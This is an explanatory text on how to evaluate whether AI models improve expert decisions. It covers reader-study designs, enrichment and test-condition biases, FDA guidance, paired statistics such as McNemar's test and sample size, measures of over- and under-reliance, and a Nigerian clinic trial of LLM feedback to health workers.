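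The second mistake can make a radiologist's estimate worse. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has detected only the same shadow, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the AI only half weight multiplies the odds by two, the square root of four, and gets 67%. That radiologist has underused the AI, but seeing its prediction has still made the estimate less accurate.

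Perfectly combining the radiologists' readings with the AI's predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.88, so combining them could have helped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings properly.

Using several layouts let the researchers check for the biases of each. In the crossover, radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction they could see but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, so the two weeks between sessions seem to have been long enough for them to forget it. Practice made radiologists faster but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. When the researchers used only each radiologist's first condition, which no earlier condition could have affected, the results were statistically indistinguishable from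 the main ones. The order of the readings is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

The crossover took a lot of the radiologists' time. At an average of 166 seconds a patient, 240 readings take about 11 hours, and the researchers had to find a Vietnamese hospital group that could guarantee that its radiologists would take part over several months.

### How test conditions change decisions

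If 1 patient in 100 has a certain cancer, researchers need about 5,000 ordinary scans to get 50 with cancer. Instead, they usually add extra scans with cancer. This is called **enrichment**. If half the scans in a study show cancer, readers who notice this may start to expect it and report it more readily, which the FDA calls context bias.

Enrichment also changes how often a positive decision is correct. Suppose a doctor has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In a study where half the patients have cancer, 90% of the patients she calls back will have it. In a clinic where 1 in 100 has it, only about 8% will. Researchers can correct this figure if they know how common the cancer is in the clinic, but they can't easily work out what she would have decided if she had expected fewer cancers.

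Researchers may also add unusually difficult cases. If the model helps most with those, the study will overstate the model's benefit in everyday practice. The FDA accepts some additions of this kind but advises against choosing cases by how well the model does on them.

If the Colorado-style score and the screeners disagree on 80 of 1,000 referrals, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 8 disagreements, too few to learn much from. The county could instead use all 80 disagreements and a random 80 of the 920 agreements, then count each agreement 11.5 times in the analysis to restore the true mix. But screeners might soon stop paying attention to a score that differed from their own judgment on half the referrals.

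Experts may also be less careful in a study because they know that no patient depends on their answers, or more careful because someone is checking. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients at Stanford, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. They also offered some participants a chance of a $120 bonus for accurate answers, which made no significant difference to the results. These findings are reassuring for radiologists who already work remotely, since the study closely resembled their job, but less so for child-welfare screeners, who normally decide as a team.

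Studies often leave out information, colleagues or deadlines that shape real decisions. In this experiment, radiologists did worse without the clinical history, so a study that withheld it would compare the model with weakened experts. The effect of the AI was about the same with and without the history, but that may not hold for a model that also uses the history. A screener with no deadline may notice in the file what they would otherwise have learned from the score, in which case the study will understate how much the score helps a team that has ten minutes.

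### A fraud experiment with a more realistic set-up

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, tests how much such details matter. It modifies an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021) with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. A model scores each purchase for its risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high ones, and the analysts decide most of those in between. Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were more accurate when they also saw an explanation of the score, which listed the facts that most raised or lowered it.

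In the earlier experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts review in their ordinary work. The analysts had to accept or reject each purchase, although they could normally pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured accuracy, which counts a mistake on a $10 purchase the same as a mistake on a $1,000 purchase.

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate and the option to pass a purchase on. They brought back the same three analysts and gave them 500 new purchases under each condition. The purchases differed between conditions, so the comparison was randomised, not paired. They tested three methods of explanation and two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random facts and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp.

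The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through mistakes. Letting a fraud through cost three times the value of the purchase. Blocking an honest customer cost 0.8 times the value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking an honest purchase therefore cost about 27% as much as letting through a fraud of the same value.

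| | Purchase details only | With score | With score and real explanation | With score and sham explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9–83.2% | 81.2–82.7% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4–40.5% | 29.9–38.7% |
| Honest purchases blocked | 18.7% | 12.0% | 8.0–12.1% | 9.5–10.0% |
| Revenue lost | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.7–11.6% | 9.0–9.7% |
| Seconds per purchase | 79 | 51 | 58–67 | 56–62 |

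The score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught hardly any more fraud, which was the costlier problem, and the researchers found no appreciable change in lost revenue. Measuring only accuracy would have made the score look like a clear improvement to the analysts' decisions.

Adding real explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often. The sham explanations led to similar decisions but left the analysts less confident than the real ones did.

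The researchers changed several parts of the set-up at once, so the experiment can't show which change produced the different result. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 frauds, so even the drop of about 10 percentage points in the share of frauds caught could be due to chance.

Another weakness is that all three analysts worked first with the purchase details, then with the score and then with the explanations. Some of the 28 seconds they saved with the score may have come from practice, which also made Agarwal's radiologists faster. Practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down again when the explanations appeared, though they may have needed time to get used to a new screen.

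### What the FDA asks for

US rules require makers of several kinds of detection software to show that it improves how well people read scans. The FDA's final 2022 guidance describes how to do this but is not binding. It applies to software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, though most of its advice would suit a reader study in any field.

The FDA generally recommends a study in which many readers judge many cases, and ideally every reader judges every case both with and without the model. Before the study begins, the company should write down what would count as success and justify the number of readers and cases. The main measure should usually be the AUROC or something similar, with sensitivity and specificity reported as well. The statistical analysis has to allow for differences between readers as well as between cases.

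Studies usually compare readers' performance with and without the software. The FDA asks separately for the performance of the software alone, but this guidance does not require readers using the software to outperform it.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to let some manufacturers skip FDA review before selling new radiology AI. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition argued radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product less safe or effective. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a mistake. It also said that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of product, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

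The FDA's more general guidance on AI devices is still a draft from January 2025, which the agency plans to finalise in the year to September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA (2026) is still asking for public comment on how to test devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some of the options, including running a device without affecting patients' care, having clinicians judge its output, and studying it prospectively with patients.

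## Calculating the difference from paired decisions

At the end of a reader study, researchers have two decisions on every case and a reference standard that shows which were right. In an invented example, a doctor judges 400 past X-rays for fractures, once without a model and once with it.

| | Right with the model | Wrong with the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the model | 300 | 20 | 320 |
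| Wrong without the model | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

Her accuracy rises from 80% (320 of 400) without the model to 85% (340 of 400) with it. The gain comes entirely from the 60 **discordant pairs**, the X-rays she judged correctly in only one of the two conditions. She judged 40 of these correctly only with the model and 20 only without it, a net gain of 20 correct decisions in 400, or 5 percentage points.

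### Could the gain be luck?

Because doctors are not perfectly consistent, a few discordant pairs would appear even if the model had no effect. In that case, each pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. **McNemar's test** measures how surprising the actual split would then be. If *b* is the number of cases right only with the model and *c* the number right only without it, the test statistic is

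(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67.

The **p-value** is about 0.01, meaning that if the model made no difference, about 1 study in 100 would have a split at least this uneven.

The formula is an approximation. For small studies, textbooks often recommend an "exact" version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives a p-value of 0.013 for the doctor's X-rays. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of studies where there is no real effect. The exact test averaged only 2%, which makes it more likely to miss real effects. The simple formula sometimes exceeded 5%, but its worst rate was 5.4%. A compromise, the **mid-p** version, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. It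 never exceeded 5% and detected almost as many real effects as the simple formula.

For the doctor, the mid-p version also gives about 0.01, so the choice of test hardly matters, but it can matter in a small study. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem-cell transplant. Seven children changed for the worse and one for the better. The simple formula gives a p-value of 0.034, the mid-p version 0.039 and the exact test 0.070, so only the exact test's result is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

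A p-value does not show how large the gain is. For that, the researchers need a confidence interval. The standard error of the gain is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √59 / 400 = 1.9 percentage points,

where *n* is the number of cases. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 5, from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. If the hospital had decided in advance that a gain under 2 points was not worth having, this study would not settle the matter.

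A common mistake is to analyse the two sets of decisions as if they came from different X-rays. The standard error becomes

√(0.80 × 0.20/400 + 0.85 × 0.15/400) = 2.7 percentage points,

and the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero. The same data now seem compatible with no benefit. The mistaken analysis allows for a difference in difficulty that a paired comparison rules out.

### How many cases a study needs

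A study's **power** is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Let *p*₁ be the share of cases they expect to be right only with the model and *p*₂ the share right only without it. The number of cases needed is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + 0.84√(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a dental trial, gives the same formula. With the doctor's rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives a sample size of about 470 X-rays. A study that used different X-rays for the two conditions would need about 900 in each, or 1,800 altogether. The paired study needs about half as many readings (940) and a reference standard for only about a quarter as many X-rays.

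How much pairing reduces the number of cases needed depends on how many pairs are discordant, which is hard to guess. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, the discordant share must be at least 5%, the difference between the two accuracies. If being right with the model were unrelated to being right without it, the share would be 29%, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* treats as the upper limit. The study needs about 155 cases if the share is 5% and about 910 if it is 29%.

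Researchers often estimate the share of discordant cases from a small pilot, which can mislead them. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* describes a comparison of four AI models on the same intensive-care patients. In a pilot with 30 patients, two of the models were discordant on 11, with 7 favouring one model and 4 the other, a difference in accuracy of 10 percentage points. But the researchers planned to detect an 18-point difference and calculated that they needed 156 patients. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 440 patients at the strict significance threshold they had chosen.

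These calculations treat all errors alike. To check missed fractures separately, researchers run the test only on X-rays that show a fracture. If a quarter of all the X-rays show one, finding 470 fractures takes about 1,900 X-rays.

### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Suppose the model was right about 340 of the 400 X-rays and wrong about the other 60. Splitting the doctor's results into these two groups shows where the gain came from.

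| Correct decisions | Model right (340) | Model wrong (60) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 290 (85%) | 30 (50%) | 320 (80%) |
| Doctor with the model | 330 (97%) | 10 (17%) | 340 (85%) |
| Model alone | 340 (100%) | 0 | 340 (85%) |

On her own, the doctor made 50 errors in cases where the model was right. With the model's output, she got 40 of these cases right, and the 10 remaining errors are under-reliance. The model was wrong in 60 cases. The doctor would have caught 30 of these errors on her own but caught only 10 when she saw the output, so the other 20 are over-reliance.

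The model alone also scores 85%, so the assisted doctor beats only one of the two baselines. She and the model disagree on 20 X-rays, and each is correct on 10 of them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a small advantage for either.

A final accuracy of 85% doesn't reveal any of this. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that very different behaviour can produce the same score. With a 70%-accurate model, a person who is right 70% of the time may be following anything from 40% to 100% of its outputs. They also work out the score of somebody who can't tell good outputs from bad. If the model's accuracy is *q* and the person follows a random share *f* of its outputs, a yes-or-no decision will be right with probability

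*fq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*).

The doctor's final decision matched the model's on 380 X-rays, or 95%. Someone who followed the model on a random 95% of X-rays and rejected its output on the rest would score 81.5%. The doctor scored higher than that, so she has some ability to spot the model's mistakes. If she had used her 20 rejections only on wrong outputs, she would have scored 90%.

The counts of over- and under-reliance are less certain than the overall gain, especially if weeks passed between the two readings. Some of the 20 correct answers that became wrong may have changed because the doctor is inconsistent. Inconsistency adds about equally to both kinds of discordant pair, so on average it cancels out of the 5-point gain but inflates the separate counts. Researchers can estimate this inconsistency by having some readers judge the same X-rays twice without the model.

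### The accuracy at which help turns into harm

The split also shows how accurate the model has to be. When it is right, its output adds 40 correct decisions per 340, or 11.8 points. When it is wrong, its output costs 20 per 60, or 33.3 points. If its accuracy is *q* and these rates stay the same, the doctor's accuracy changes by

11.8*q* − 33.3(1 − *q*) percentage points.

The model's effect on the doctor's score is zero when *q* = 33.3 / (11.8 + 33.3), or about 74%. A wrong output lowers her score nearly three times as much as a right one raises it, so the model has to be right nearly three times as often as it is wrong to leave her score unchanged. At 70% accuracy, showing her the model's output would lower her score by 1.8 points.

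A slightly worse model would make the combination look better relative to the baselines. If the model were 80% accurate and the rates held, the doctor alone would score 78.2%, the model alone 80% and the doctor with the model 81%. The combination beats both baselines only when the model's accuracy is between 74% and 85%. Above 85%, the doctor loses more correct decisions by rejecting right outputs than she gains by rejecting wrong ones.

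The 74% figure is rough because the harm from a wrong output was estimated from only 60 X-rays. The 95% interval for that harm is about 23 to 46 points, which puts the break-even accuracy between 66% and 80%, even if the benefit of a right output is known exactly.

The rates may also change when the model's accuracy does. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly came to over-rely on an accurate system and under-relied on an inaccurate one. A doctor who notices that the model is getting worse will probably follow it less, which reduces both the harm and the benefit. The calculation is most useful for a sudden drop in accuracy that nobody has noticed, such as one caused by a new scanner. Even then, the new errors might be easier or harder to spot than the old ones.

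### Several doctors reading the same X-rays

A study of one doctor can show only whether the model helps that doctor. Suppose instead that ten doctors each read the same 40 X-rays with and without the model, and the totals are the same as before. There are still 400 pairs of decisions, but they are not 400 independent observations.

In the extreme case, all ten doctors respond to each X-ray in the same way. The 60 discordant pairs then come from six X-rays. The model helped on four of them and hurt on two. A four-to-two split could easily be luck (p > 0.4), yet McNemar's test on all 400 pairs would give a p-value of 0.01. Real doctors agree less, but an unusual X-ray will often mislead several of them. Each doctor's decisions are also related to one another, because some doctors use the model better than others.

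**Multi-reader multi-case analysis** allows for both problems. Researchers calculate each reader's gain, using accuracy, AUROC or another measure, and average the gains. If *J* readers each judge *N* cases both ways, the variance of that average, which is its standard error squared, is approximately

*A*/*J* + *B*/*N* + *C*/(*J* × *N*).

Here *A* is how much the true gain varies between readers, *B* is how much it varies between cases, and *C* covers everything else, including readers' inconsistency. Adding more X-rays shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. If the gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 4 points, a study with five readers will have a standard error of at least 4/√5, or about 1.8 points, however many X-rays they read.

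To estimate how much the cases affect all the readers together, researchers can recalculate every reader's score once for each case, with only that case left out. If the readers' scores tend to rise and fall together, the readers are finding the same cases hard. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the most common methods and software for planning such a study. It uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. To detect an AUROC difference of 0.05 with 80% power, a similar study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

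Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study meant to draw conclusions about other readers. With fewer, they suggest treating the readers as **fixed**, which means dropping the *A*/*J* term and drawing conclusions only about the readers who took part. This narrows the interval, which can make an otherwise non-significant difference significant. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated the quality of scans. With the observers treated as fixed, one new method of producing standard-dose images scored significantly better than the old one on two questions, but neither difference was significant once the researchers allowed for variation between observers.

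The reader study in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* allowed for variation in both readers and cases. AI improved the readers' AUROC modestly and made them faster, but did not significantly change their accuracy. In their reanalysis of chest X-ray and melanoma studies, Khosravi and Huo clustered their standard errors by reader. This accounts for differences between clinicians, but not for several clinicians finding the same case difficult, so these standard errors may be too small.

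### Published measures of reliance

Researchers have proposed many ways to summarise how people use a model's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several, which lead to very different conclusions about the doctor with the 400 X-rays. She and the model initially disagreed on 80 of them. The model was right on 50 of these, and she was right on the other 30.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
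|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions matching the model, by all decisions | 380/400 = 95% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the model's answer, by initial disagreements | 60/80 = 75% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final decisions after a disagreement, by initial disagreements | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | Errors she corrected, by errors the model could have corrected | 40/50 = 80% |
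| Relative self-reliance | Correct answers she kept, by correct answers the model contradicted | 10/30 = 33% |

The first two measure how much she relies on the model, whether or not she should. **Weight of advice** also measures this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as how far people move a numerical answer towards the model's.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The first is the share of good advice a person follows, and the second is the share of bad advice a person rejects. Both leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the model or reached the same conclusion independently.

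Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Without an explanation, people followed 30% of the good advice and rejected 72% of the bad. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, they followed 39% of the good advice and rejected 69% of the bad. The increase was barely statistically significant, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

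Without explanations, the AI's advice lowered people's accuracy from 55.5% to 53.9%. But the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, although it was normally 86% accurate. If we reweight the results to the AI's normal accuracy, as in the break-even calculation, its advice would have raised people's accuracy by about 9 points. This assumes that people would have responded to the AI in the same way, and that they were equally good at judging the reviews it got right and the ones it got wrong.

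Researchers don't agree on how to define over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten counted every wrong final decision that followed a wrong output as over-reliance, which would give the doctor 50 instances. Another ten used Schemmer's approach, which would exclude the 30 decisions she would have got wrong anyway and leave 20. The remaining two used a scheme that also classifies the cases where person and model agreed at first. Twenty of the 22 studies tested members of the public or other novices, so they are weak evidence of how doctors or social workers would score.

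A score for appropriate reliance can also rise when people get no better at judging advice. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explaining the model's advice increased how often people followed good advice or overrode bad advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the model more, and this increase did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. Since the model was right 75% of the time, following it more often was enough to raise the score. People overrode about 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them.

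### Judging reliance without hindsight

These counts of over- and under-reliance depend on knowing afterwards who was right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that they therefore mix bad judgment with bad luck. If a model is right in 90% of a certain kind of disagreement, a doctor who can't tell when it is wrong should follow it every time, yet one in ten of those decisions will still count as over-reliance.

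The usual definition can also give contradictory advice. When people with a model do worse than the model alone, it seems they should follow it more. But researchers often find that most of these people's errors came from following wrong outputs, which suggests they should follow it less.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree. They compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often each side is right in each kind of case. They divide the person's lost score into **reliance loss**, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and **discrimination loss**, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

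Suppose that 60 of the doctor's 80 disagreements with the model concern adults and 20 concern children. The model is right in 45 of the adult cases and 5 of the children's. The best policy is to follow it for adults and ignore it for children, which gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct decisions. The doctor made 50. She followed the model in 60 of the 80 disagreements, as often as the best policy would, so her reliance loss is zero and all 10 lost decisions are discrimination loss. Telling her that the model is unreliable for children could help, but telling her to trust it less would not address the problem. Even the best policy would produce 15 cases of over-reliance and 5 of under-reliance by Schemmer's definition.

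Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from combining their judgments with the AI's. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI together could outperform the AI alone.

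The ideal score is hard to calculate when every case is different. With only one example of each kind, a computer can memorize the right answer to every case, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be. Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar cases and test the resulting policy on held-out data, which gives a more conservative estimate. Both estimates require the person's unassisted answer to each case.

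## Deciding which of two decisions was better

A later scan can show whether a doctor was right about a suspected fracture. A treatment plan is harder to grade, because it combines choices about tests, drugs and advice, and two good doctors may write different plans for the same patient. Someone has to judge whether the plan made with the model is better than the one made without it, and judges may disagree.

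### Who could judge

The easiest person to ask which decision was better is the user, who knows what she first intended and what the advice changed. But she usually doesn't know which of her decisions were wrong, and researchers can't hide from her which ones she made with the model's help.

A panel of outside experts can compare the two decisions afterwards by reading the record. Its members may be better trained than the user, and researchers can hide from them which decision was assisted. The panel can't consider anything nobody wrote down, so thorough notes may make a poor decision look good.

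A second expert who examines the same person can judge the two decisions using information that never reaches the record, such as how ill a patient looked. This requires a second consultation, and the expert may favour whichever plan is closer to their own.

An objective test, such as a blood test for malaria, does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. But it covers only one condition. It also can't show on its own that a decision was unreasonable, because a doctor who orders tests sensibly will still get many negative results.

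These methods all produce a **process measure**, which describes how well someone made a decision rather than what happened afterwards.

### Four kinds of judge in two Nigerian clinics

Earlier trials of language models in working clinics, including Penda Health's in Kenya, relied on reviewers who read the records later. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used all four kinds of judge in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Such workers have a three-year diploma and are in practice the main source of care in some rural parts of the country.

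Each of 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model read the worker's notes and gave feedback in the role of a supervising doctor, and the worker could then revise the plan. This is the sequential layout, so every patient had an unassisted plan and an assisted one.

A physician examined the patient afresh, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment, so the clinics did not act on either of the health worker's two plans. Research staff then offered extra laboratory tests for three common conditions. That evening or the next day, with any extra results available, the same physician rated the health worker's plans, labelled only A and B.

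The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the model's feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and reported an error by the model in 0.5%. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the feedback had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

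The physicians saw much less improvement. They rated plans for 450 of the 491 patients whose labels the software had properly randomized. Three academic doctors from a university and teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the records of 59 patients, two doctors per patient. The table shows how often each group judged a plan not completely appropriate.

| Judges | Patients | Unassisted plans with an error | Change with the model (95% interval) |
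|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| On-site physicians, reviewed cases only | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Academic doctors | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points (−24.4 to −7.2) |

The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or one plan as much more harmful than the other. Their result therefore doesn't estimate the benefit for ordinary patients, but it does let readers compare the two groups of judges on the same cases.

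The physicians' more detailed answers were mixed. With the model, the share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that left out needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

Physicians also placed each plan on a scale of healthy time lost. To guide them, the researchers gave estimates for familiar mistakes: about 5 hours for giving a child an unnecessary course of antibiotics, 11 weeks for leaving a child's malaria untreated, and 28 years for failing to give the right antibiotics to a child with septic shock. The unassisted plans lost an average of about 1,018 hours, or six weeks. The assisted plans lost 147 fewer hours on average, but the interval for that difference runs from 840 fewer to 545 more. A few very serious errors can dominate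 such an average, so 450 patients are too few to measure it precisely.

The gain was small partly because the workers could hardly tell good advice from bad. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each one with the physician's plan. About 53% would have moved the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second.

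### Why the doctors disagreed

When the researchers read the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model had prompted workers to do more for these patients, and the academics expected a larger health benefit from this than the on-site physicians did.

Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have been right. The academics had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine and may have known more about the patients' future risks. If they were right, the on-site physicians' ratings understate the model's benefit.

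The on-site physicians may instead have known something the academics didn't. They had met the patients and may have thought treating their blood pressure would not solve the problem they came with, was not their priority, or would not work. The academics could read the physicians' notes and every test result, but those might not have included these impressions.

The two groups may also have disagreed about what the clinic was for. The researchers instructed the model to mention high blood pressure only when there were signs of a severe heart condition, "as it is a low priority". In the sample feedback they published, the model still listed a reading of 163/107 first. The academics may have given credit for care that the clinic's guidelines discouraged. Following the patients for several years might have resolved that disagreement if the workers' plans had been carried out, but better blinding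 would not have.

The academics reported a serious error in the on-site physician's own care in only two of the encounters they reviewed. This makes it less likely that the physicians were incompetent, though a doctor can treat patients well and still judge someone else's plan poorly.

The disagreement went beyond blood pressure. Researchers often measure agreement with **Cohen's kappa**, which is

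κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a plan would cause short-term harm, kappa between physician and academic was 0.06 for one academic and 0.03 for the other. This is partly because the physicians were much stricter about these cases, expecting short-term harm from about 90% of the unassisted plans, while the academics expected it from 50%. With rates that far apart, chance alone produces about 50% agreement and the highest possible agreement is about 60%, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.2. Agreement was better on which plans were among the most harmful, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.55.

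With only 59 patients, the size of the gap between the judges is also uncertain. The two estimates of the change in errors differ by 12 points, with an interval from about −1 to 25 if we treat the estimates as independent. The judges differed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. The academics chose the assisted plan 25 points more often than the unassisted one, while the physicians chose it 7 points less often.

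The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the harm. It predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unassisted plans in the main sample, whereas the physicians predicted it from 52%. GPT-5's ratings showed no significant improvement when plans were made with the model's help. An AI judge is inexpensive, but this one rated almost every plan harmful, so its ratings left little room to distinguish between plans.

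### What the laboratory tests showed

The extra tests covered malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Research staff asked about symptoms and offered a test to anyone who might need one, whether or not the physician had ordered it. They counted patients without symptoms as not having the condition unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
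| Patients with a result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tests ordered for patients without it: unassisted / assisted / physician | 300 / 278 / 129 | 25 / 38 / 11 | 37 / 60 / 16 |
| Patients with it but no test ordered: unassisted / assisted / physician | 2 / 3 / 6 | 13 / 12 / 12 | 45 / 44 / 45 |

With the model, workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for people without malaria, but 36 more tests for urinary infection and anaemia for people without the condition being tested for. They detected one more urinary infection, one more case of anaemia and one fewer case of malaria. In the malaria case, the model's advice was to confirm that the test was positive before treating the patient, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

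The extra tests might still be worthwhile. A urine test costs about 50 cents, and the workers found one more infection for about every 14 extra tests with a known result. Abaluck and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the costs and benefits. They also checked whether the planned treatment matched the test results. In plans made without the model, 7.4% of the decisions about whether to treat one of the three conditions were wrong. The model reduced this by only 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

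The same test results can be used to check the physicians' first plans, which included no test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia or for 12 of the 15 with a urinary infection. A health worker's plan could therefore become more like the physician's without becoming better. The physicians knew the test results by the time they rated the workers' plans, so their ratings should be more reliable than their first plans.

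### Order, labels and guesses

Physicians had to rate plan A before they could open plan B, and they tended to judge whichever plan came first more harshly. They found an error in the first plan 2.7 percentage points more often than in the second. This difference is three times the model's apparent effect, but it is only borderline significant. They also chose the first plan as the less harmful one 7.2 percentage points less often than the second.

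Random labels should cancel out this order effect, but for the first few weeks a software fault labelled the unassisted plan as plan A every time. Physicians judged the assisted plan less harmful 2.8 points more often than the unassisted one, a difference that could easily be chance. If nobody had noticed the fault and it had lasted throughout the study, the order effect would have added 7.2 points in the model's favour, and the resulting difference of about 10 points would have looked statistically significant.

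The researchers corrected the fault by 25 February 2025 and excluded all earlier ratings from their analysis, a decision they registered when they discovered the problem. They kept all 660 patients for the laboratory results, which didn't depend on the labels. They adjusted the remaining ratings for order and ran a separate analysis using only the rating of plan A for each patient, which no earlier rating could have influenced. In that analysis, the estimated change in errors was −1.6 points instead of −0.9, but this estimate is much less precise because it compares different patients.

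Hiding the labels matters because judges who know which treatment a patient received tend to favour the new one. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of this problem in medical trials. Three of them, covering 83 trials, compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trial. Without blinding, the odds ratio for a bad outcome was 14% lower. If half the patients in each group had a bad outcome, an unblinded assessor would typically record one for about 46% of the treated group. One study that compared different trials and adjusted for other differences found no such exaggeration, but Pitre and colleagues consider that evidence very weak. The danger is small for outcomes that require no interpretation, such as death (*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*), but rating a treatment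 plan requires a great deal of interpretation.

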